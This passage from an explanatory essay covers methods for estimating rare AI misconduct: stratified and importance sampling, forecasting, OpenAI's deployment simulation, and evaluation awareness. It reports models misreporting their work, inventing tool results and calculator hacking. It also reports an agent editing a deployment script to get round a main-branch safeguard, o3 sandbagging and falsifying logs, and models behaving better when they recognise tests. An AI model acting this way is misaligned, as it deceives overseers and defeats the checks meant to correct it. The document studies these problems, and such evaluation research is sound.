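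The formula also requires the rates that the evaluator is trying to measure. In the Polish survey, the researchers first studied 235 small districts to see how much they varied and then sampled 1,621. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can do worse than sampling each stratum in proportion to its size, and he recommended proportional sampling when researchers don't know in advance what they will want to measure.

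Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, get their first guess from a cheaper model. It answers every question in a benchmark ten times, and they sort the questions into five strata by how much the meaning of its answers varies. They estimate √(p(1−p)) for each stratum from how consistent the answers were, and add a constant of 0.75. Since √(p(1−p)) is never more than 0.5, no stratum is sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another, apart from rounding. This limits the damage if the cheaper model is misleading.

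With 70 graded answers, their method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform random sampling, and on average it needed 23% less grading for the same precision. They also prove that the estimate is right on average however the grading is divided, as long as at least one question from each stratum is graded, so a bad guess reduces precision but doesn't introduce bias. These were tests of knowledge and reasoning, in which mistakes are fairly common. For rare misconduct, the method could save more grading, but the risk of a bad guess is also larger.

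Liu and colleagues also tried giving each question its own probability of selection, but this did no better than uniform sampling. When the cheap model was confident about a question that the target model found hard, the question had a low chance of selection and so a huge weight if it was selected. The same thing can happen with pivotal moments. In the sample that is best for estimating total harm, each routine turn stands for about 1,540 others. If the evaluator has misclassified a pivotal turn as routine and a severe incident occurs in it, that single turn adds 154,000 to the estimated harm, when the true total is about 50,000. The method would still be right on average over many samples, but an evaluator with only one sample could get an estimate that is far off.

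### Rare outputs from a single prompt

So far each turn has either contained misconduct or not. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the two figures were 1.0% and 27%.

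The 74% includes any request that drew at least one harmful answer, even if the other 9,999 of its 10,000 answers were harmless, so it isn't a rate of misconduct. It does show that one harmless answer is weak evidence that a request will never draw a harmful one. At a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query means about one harmful answer a day.

Measuring such small probabilities by brute force is expensive. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which applies the logic of Horvitz–Thompson weighting to the outputs of a model. They create a second version of the model, called the proposal model, that behaves badly more often, sample answers from it, and correct for the difference:

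estimated risk = (1/k) × sum of [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

For each of the k answers xᵢ, p is the probability that the original model would give it, q is the probability that the proposal model would, and h is 1 if a grader judges the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the proposal model gives it half the time. About 250 of 500 samples from the proposal model will contain that answer, each with a weight of p/q = 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability of 0.0001. An evaluator who took 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of seeing the answer.

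The proposal model has to be different enough from the original to misbehave often, but similar enough to misbehave in the same ways. Angell and colleagues make it by adjusting the original's internal activity, then blend the two models' behavior to keep them similar. They also use some of the requests to search for settings that should give the most stable estimates. The blending helps meet the strict requirement that the proposal model be able to produce every answer the original could. A harmful answer that it can't produce has no chance of being sampled, just as a routine turn has no chance of being included in a sample of only pivotal moments.

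On the harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across all their tests, Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also measured flattery and made-up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviors. The comparison is unreliable for the rarest behaviors, because something that happens once in 10,000 answers appears only about once in 10,000 ordinary samples.

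### One prompt and its neighbours

Because their estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could check whether the exact wording of a prompt matters. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests, keeping the meaning the same and not trying to trick the model being tested. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude between versions. For example, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million when the prompt asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 19% when it asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs most potently.

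That example is the worst of 25 versions, so it shows how far the probability can move rather than how far it usually does. Some of the lowest estimates, such as five in a trillion, are also too small to check by ordinary sampling. But when Angell and colleagues sampled normally from the versions with the highest estimated risk, harmful answers appeared sooner, which supports the high estimates. They conclude that the estimate for a single query is "a poor proxy for deployment behavior".

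This is a serious problem for staged moments. The pivotal rate of 10% in the invented example could mean that the agent has a 10% chance of misbehaving in every pivotal turn, or that it always misbehaves in a tenth of them and never in the rest. In the second case, staging one moment and running it a thousand times would give either 0% or 100%, and the result would look very precise. Running a thousand different moments once each would give about 10% in both cases.

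Neyman compared choosing a few large districts to betting £100 at once instead of making a hundred separate bets. Repeating one scenario is a similar gamble. Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times, which gives some information about that scenario, but the number of scenarios matters more for estimating how models behave at pivotal moments in general.

Angell and colleagues' experiments have other limits that matter for agents. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. They tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. Applying the method to a run of many turns also requires a model of how the user would respond, and the run's weight becomes the product of every turn's p/q ratio. If the two models differed by just 10% at each of 120 turns, always in the same direction, the weight would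 differ from 1 by a factor of about 90,000. A few runs would then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues also chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble, and they describe sampling from ordinary "safe" prompts as a valuable next step.

### Forecasting beyond the sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of queries to predict failures too rare to appear in that sample. They estimate the probability that each query produces a failure, even if it never does so in testing, and look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

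The method converts each query's probability p of producing the behavior to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score should form roughly a straight line when plotted against that score. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, the fitted line gives a probability of 0.01% for the one-in-100 query and 0.1% for the one-in-1,000 query. Extending it predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behavior about 2% of the time.

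Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst-case probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for this kind of forecast, including some with only 100 test queries, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the probability, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time.

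Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned actions. A model wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in various jobs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed them while answering multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no set in the test sample made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the forecasts of the bad answer's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

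Forecasting weakens the case against random sampling, because a sample can help predict failures too rare to appear in it. Forecasting also captures risk that a search for the worst prompt would miss. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, though no single query looks dangerous.

But the forecast depends on a smooth progression from the sampled queries to the worse ones. If an agent commits sabotage only when it finds an unguarded cache and has a motive to use it, that behavior may not affect the probabilities for ordinary coding sessions. An evaluator would have to stage that situation to see the sabotage. Jones and colleagues argue, though, that searching directly for bad behavior has its own errors, since an evaluator can find cases too rare ever to come up, or look in the wrong place and find nothing.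 They suggest weighing the assumptions of the two approaches against each other, which seems right.

Most of their experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, or of a keyword in it, because this took little compute. Importance sampling offers a better input. Angell and colleagues used their risk estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was easier than forecasting new situations, because a random split would have put versions of almost every original request in both groups.

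The probabilities of much rarer events are still hard to estimate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often tiny models would produce particular tokens on random inputs, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model and found the true probabilities by testing about four billion inputs. Importance sampling did best overall, but it has to find at least one input that triggers the output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest outputs it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero.

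One alternative that Parulekar and Liu tested extrapolates from the model's internal activity and tends to overestimate rare risks. Their own method was less biased and often did better when they penalised errors in both directions about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the alternative could do better. The best way to estimate a catastrophic risk therefore depends on the harm from each kind of mistake, much as the best way to divide a sample depends on the harm from each kind of incident.

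### When the population changes

All these corrections apply to the population the evaluator sampled, which may differ from the one the system meets after release. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but note that attackers may adapt to a new model and users may try new things as models become more capable. An agent with more permissions will also reach more pivotal moments. If the share of pivotal moments in the invented example doubled to 1%, the overall rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.15% even if the agent behaved as before in each stratum.

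If the rates within strata stay the same, the evaluator can update the shares from recent traffic without running new tests, which is a good reason to publish results for each stratum as well as the total. But the rates may change if the model recognises staged moments as tests or if users put it under new kinds of pressure. Weights based on old traffic can't correct for these changes or for grading errors. If the routine rate is 0.05%, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless turn in a thousand would make routine misconduct look three times as common as it is.

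## A direct test of hard prompts against ordinary traffic

A developer with records of ordinary conversations can avoid most of this weighting by drawing conversations at random, having a new model answer them, and counting the bad answers. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for three releases in the GPT-5 series and compared their forecasts with what the models did in real use. They also tried to forecast some of the same rates from Challenging Prompts, the company's collection of past failures. This is an unusually direct test of highlight sampling against representative sampling. Representative sampling did better, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

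### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that aren't yet on the researchers' list.
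4. The researchers fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehavior. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The forecast needs no weights because the sample is representative, and real conversations give the model few clues that anyone is testing it.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing search results. GPT-5 graded the last response in each conversation.

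The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests in early March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20. The model was already public by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

### Hard prompts as a forecast

The simulation was compared with two other forecasts. One was based on Challenging Prompts and was possible for only nine kinds of harmful content. The other assumed that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

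These are the figures for GPT-5.4 in the nine categories. The last three columns are per 100,000 turns:

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | Forecast from simulation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
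| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

Failure rates on the hard prompts were higher than in real use for some kinds of failure and lower for others. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in response to 5.7% of the hard prompts, about 146 times the rate in real use. It failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but in real use it failed in this way about 11 times per 100,000 turns.

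No single correction would turn the failure percentages on the hard prompts into real rates, because the percentage is about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times the real rate for graphic violence. Graphic violence was the second most common problem on the hard prompts but only the fifth in real use.

OpenAI chose the prompts because earlier models had failed on them, which explains the overestimates. It probably explains the zeros too, because the prompts get easier as developers fix those failures, and they may not include the requests that a new model handles badly.

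OpenAI doesn't read the raw scores as rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, warns that error rates on the set are "not representative of average production traffic". To turn the scores into a forecast, Williams and colleagues fitted this equation separately for each category:

log q = α log x + β

Here x is the share of hard prompts a model failed and q is its rate of misbehavior in real use. They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used the fit to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. The first three models failed 24.1%, 29.4% and 19.0% of the harassment prompts, and their rates in real use were 32.0, 70.4 and 56.0 per 100,000 turns. In the best fit, α is about 0.43, so doubling the failure rate on hard prompts goes with about 35% more harassment in real use. GPT-5.4 failed 21.0% of the prompts, which gives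 a forecast of 47.6 per 100,000 turns.

This is a reasonable use of highlight sampling. It assumes only that scores on hard prompts rise and fall with ordinary behavior, not that hard prompts are typical. But three models are very few for estimating two parameters. The equation also doesn't work for a score of zero, because zero has no logarithm. The researchers therefore added half a failure to each count and one to each total, and when a model fails no prompts, the forecast depends heavily on that adjustment. The forecasts for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing were far too low.

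The scores can also change. Williams and colleagues used figures in which GPT-5.2 failed 2.1% of the hate prompts, so GPT-5.4's 5.7% correctly pointed to an increase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives GPT-5.2's failure rate as 7.3%, which would have pointed to a decrease. According to the card, OpenAI tests the latest versions of earlier models, and results vary somewhat. The card also attributes a poor hate score for GPT-5.5 to requests to translate hateful text, a task OpenAI's policies allow.

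### Did misbehavior go up or down?

Before a release, a developer may care most about whether the new model will be worse than the old one. Across the three releases and nine kinds of content, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

The two methods disagreed in only five of the 13 cases, and simulation was right each time. Three were about extremism. Every model had a 0.0% failure rate on the hard prompts in that category, so the comparison was a tie, which the researchers counted as a miss. That seems fair, because a test on which every model gets a perfect score can't be used to predict an increase, but it means much of the gap between the methods comes from one category. The other two cases were about violent wrongdoing, which became less common in use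 while failures on the hard prompts became more common.

In the 14 cases with smaller changes, Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly nine times and simulation eight times, so neither did much better than chance. Small changes matter less, but a developer doesn't know in advance which changes will be small.

### How close were the rates?

Simulation can also forecast how common each kind of misbehavior will be. Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts with the observed rates and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behavior occurs 10 times per 100,000 turns, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 times.

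A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 70 times as often as it gave harmful answers about self-harm, and someone could predict that difference without knowing anything about the new model. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed.

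The registered statistical tests were also unfavorable to simulation. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of incidents and averaged the scores across categories. Simulation beat the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

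Common kinds of misbehavior dominate this average. GPT-5.2 misstated or invented the results of its tools 65 times per 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, close to the observed 207. But for made-up facts, it forecast 127 when the observed rate was 322, so the previous rate of 268 would have been a better prediction. In the average, this error cancelled out the accurate forecast for tool results.

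Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, which makes GPT-5.2's rates hard to beat as a forecast. Simulation came closer than those rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. Developers most need to know about large changes, but this comparison favors simulation because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in categories selected for changing that much.

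The test against Challenging Prompts went better, although its result changed as the researchers revised their work:

| Forecasts | Simulation closer than the previous rate | Simulation closer than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Early March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, after improvements to the simulation | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
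| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

After seeing the results, the researchers found an error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. They also found they had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 268, which made simulation look better against the previous rate. Both corrections counted against their own method, which is reassuring. But because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome, they say nobody should treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

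The evidence that simulation forecasts rates better than hard prompts is therefore suggestive but not strong. It also covers only harmful content, because the study had no set of hard prompts for dishonesty. The study didn't compare staged crises, such as the unguarded cache, with later behavior either. Such invented scenarios might well forecast ordinary behavior less accurately than Challenging Prompts, which at least come from real users.

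### Calculator hacking

The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for information. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. Someone writing scenarios would be unlikely to imagine a failure this strange and undramatic.

The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled. Without this category, the simulation would have been almost as accurate as using the previous rate as the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

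Yet calculator hacking is also the best evidence that simulation can find new problems. When the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, the automated audit found the habit. Running the audit before release would have revealed it before any user encountered it. The original conversations didn't need to contain calculator hacking, because the new model produced it in its own responses.

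For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur more than about three times per 100,000 turns, and the audit of real conversations found none. A behavior at that threshold would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This conclusion depends on the audit catching every behavior that appears at least ten times. The only evidence that it does is calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

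### Where the errors come from

A simulation can be wrong because people start using the new model differently, or because the simulated setting doesn't match the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after GPT-5.4's release, in which the model answered messages from its own conversations instead of from GPT-5.2's.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the new model misbehaves 20 times per 100,000 turns when it replays the old model's conversations, 10 times when it replays its own, and 40 times in real use. The change in conversations explains the difference between 20 and 10. The simulated setting explains the difference between 10 and 40, because the model and the conversations are the same. The two errors partly cancel, so the original forecast of 20 is too low by only a factor of two.

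The largest errors for GPT-5.4 came mainly from the setting. With a perfect setting, the worst error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21 times. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT users, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what people will ask.

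Changes in use still matter. The rate of a given kind of misbehavior often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI updated its instructions to the models during this time, so changes in traffic may not explain all the variation. The study drew on conversations from a long period, and the researchers now think using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

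OpenAI has since changed how it reports the forecasts. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of the new and old models, so that errors common to both largely cancel. This would have improved the GPT-5.4 forecast for harassment. The simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54, which is much closer to the observed 63.4 than the original 36.5 was. But the same correction would have worsened the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing, changing it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the observed rate was 11.4.

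When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was 1.2 times for harmful content and 1.5 times for misaligned behavior. However, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much since releasing GPT-5.5 that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for that model. The method is appealing mainly because anyone with the data can check a forecast after release, and OpenAI loses that check whenever it changes the simulation without rerunning the old version.

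### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to OpenAI's older models and agreed to share what they wrote. Predictions based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. They were also right about which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

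*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. On WildChat prompts, GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although WildChat users had been talking to much older models.

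The forecasts were much worse for six categories linked to the work of agents, such as misreporting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll put these errors at about 37 times the size of the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times that they report for all the misaligned behaviors together, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Worse forecasts for these categories are also to be expected, since about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

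Sheahan and Carroll also found some of the best evidence for hard tests. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to draw out serious misconduct such as deception and resistance to oversight. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. If that result holds up, staged situations might work as well as ordinary ones for an evaluator who only wants to know which of two models behaves better.

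The two rankings may agree because good behavior in everyday conversations carries over to high-stakes situations. Or they may agree because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking would reveal much about rare and serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates, and they warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models.

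### Simulating agents

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the kind of damage the test should help prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent.

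The imitation became convincing only when that model had the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the model had none of these and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

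OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports very different results for the same two models on hard tests and ordinary work. For one test, OpenAI chose extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the assigned one. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated both models on 54,218 ordinary internal coding tasks and counted serious misbehavior, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. A monitor flagged 73 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135% of tasks) and 34 for Astra (0.063%).

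Both comparisons favor Astra, but its behavior at work wasn't perfect, despite its perfect score on the hard test. In one of the 34 cases, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. An evaluator who saw only the planted-target test would have had no reason to expect this. That test measured a different kind of misconduct, however, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

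### What the simulation leaves out

The ChatGPT study covers only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. It excludes users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that uses the models directly. People may well behave differently in a temporary chat or at work, so even a random sample of the remaining conversations may not represent all use.

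Each simulation also covers only one response. The old model wrote the earlier responses in the conversation, and the user never replies to the new model. If the new model would have flattered the user from the start, the simulation won't show how that would have changed the conversation by the tenth message. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

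Past conversations are a poor guide to uses that don't exist yet. If a new model gains the ability to control a user's computer, the old conversations won't contain the requests that this makes possible. The researchers caution that good results within the GPT-5 series don't show that the method would still work after such a change.

Rare events are harder to measure. OpenAI says the simulations in its study can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handled ten million messages a day would have 50 incidents a day. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations is far rarer. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, as in importance sampling, but no correction can reveal a failure that none of the stored conversations would trigger.

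The check after release can also miss grading errors, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the observed rate. If they fail to notice a subtle kind of deception, both rates will be close to zero and the forecast will look accurate. The graders for dishonesty rely partly on the model's written reasoning, so this risk will grow if future models' reasoning reveals less of their intentions.

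## Whether a staged moment is recognised as a test

Even correct weights give a wrong estimate if a model behaves differently because a pivotal moment looks staged. Suppose the invented agent from the earlier arithmetic, whose true overall rate of misconduct was about 0.1%, recognised the evaluator's pivotal moments as tests and misbehaved in only 1% of them instead of 10%. The weighted estimate would then be about 0.055%, little more than half the true rate. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error.

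Researchers call a model's recognition that someone is testing it *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the model mentions it. How much it distorts a result depends on two things. Let a be the fraction of staged moments that the model takes for tests, and b the fraction of similar moments in real use that it takes for tests. Let r₁ be its rate of misconduct when it suspects a test and r₂ its rate when it doesn't. Then

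measured rate − real rate = (a − b)(r₁ − r₂)

Staging causes no error if the model can't tell tests from real use, or if it can but behaves the same in both. Suppose a model recognises every staged moment and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, and that it misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. The evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%, but the rate in real use will be 9.6%. For some models, researchers have good measurements related to how often they recognise tests and how often they mistake real use for a test. It is much harder to measure how much the model's misbehaviour rate changes when it suspects a test.

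### Three measures of awareness

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed a fresh copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also had a monitor search the model's original reasoning for unprompted statements that this was a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether it behaves as people intend. A second monitor looked for metagaming.

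*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) borrows the term "metagaming" from tabletop games, where players metagame if they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario, such as whether hidden checks will catch a shortcut. It can do this without considering whether it is being tested, and even with a real user. It can also be wrong about what the graders want.

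These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| Transcripts | Detector called it a test | Model stated it was an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
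| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

The detector recognised private tests about as easily as public ones, so familiarity with published questions can't be the whole explanation. Its reasoning suggests it relied on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

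A detection rate near 100% doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in these tests. The detector was a separate copy asked to consider whether the transcript was a test, and the copy doing the work may never have considered it. A model that recognises a mathematics competition also has no obvious reason to change its answer. The three measures gave very different results in the tests for cheating. The detector recognised every transcript as a test and three-quarters contained metagaming, but the model stated that it was in an alignment test only 1.2% of the time.

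Monitors judged that awareness of being tested and metagaming affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. But the monitors judged only what the model wrote, and its written reasoning may not reflect what caused its decisions.

Deployment simulation came within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures, but this was a favorable case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversation could recognise the test from the change of style partway through. That doesn't seem to have been a problem for GPT-5.4. The simulation forecast 2.7 instances of evaluation awareness per 100,000 turns, and the observed rate was 2.2.

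### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Counting a model's statements about tests will miss any awareness it does not state. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such awareness in the internal activity of six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model was told in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt gave them a direction, which they could use to score any new prompt by how far its activity lay toward the "evaluator" end.

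At the best layer of each model, this score separated questions in an honesty test from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions. The score also barely predicted which questions would prompt a remark about testing. The correlation was always below 0.19, and for most models a random direction predicted this just as well.

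These results don't establish that the models secretly know they are in a test. A score of 0.7 is far from reliable, and it may partly reflect differences in format between test questions and real conversations. But artificially pushing the activity toward the "evaluator" end made several of the models mention tests more often, so the signal has some connection with what they write. A model's silence about testing is probably only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

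A monitor that reads all of a model's reasoning can still miss references to graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that OpenAI's o3 model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight outside the scenario, which researchers noticed only by reading many transcripts by hand.

### Whether awareness changes behavior

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests on o3 and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released version of o3 occasionally remarked that a scenario looked like an alignment test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and other researchers, provides causal evidence that this awareness made covert misbehavior less common. In those tests, r₁ was lower than r₂, and the model looked better than it was.

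During one stage of o3's training at OpenAI, the share of alignment tests in which the model stated that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though that stage aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment scenarios. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

Metagaming is less consistently connected with behavior. One test checks whether a model will falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between a late point in o3's capability training and its release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Another test checks whether a model will deliberately do badly on questions after learning that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as blocking its release. In this test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

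In both tests, misconduct moved in the same direction as metagaming, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if thinking about graders simply made a model behave better. A model may also think about oversight to work out what it can get away with, or because it cares about the score for some other reason. Much else changed in training between the two versions, so we can't tell from these figures what metagaming causes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also don't know whether o3 stopped metagaming in the log test or only stopped writing it down.

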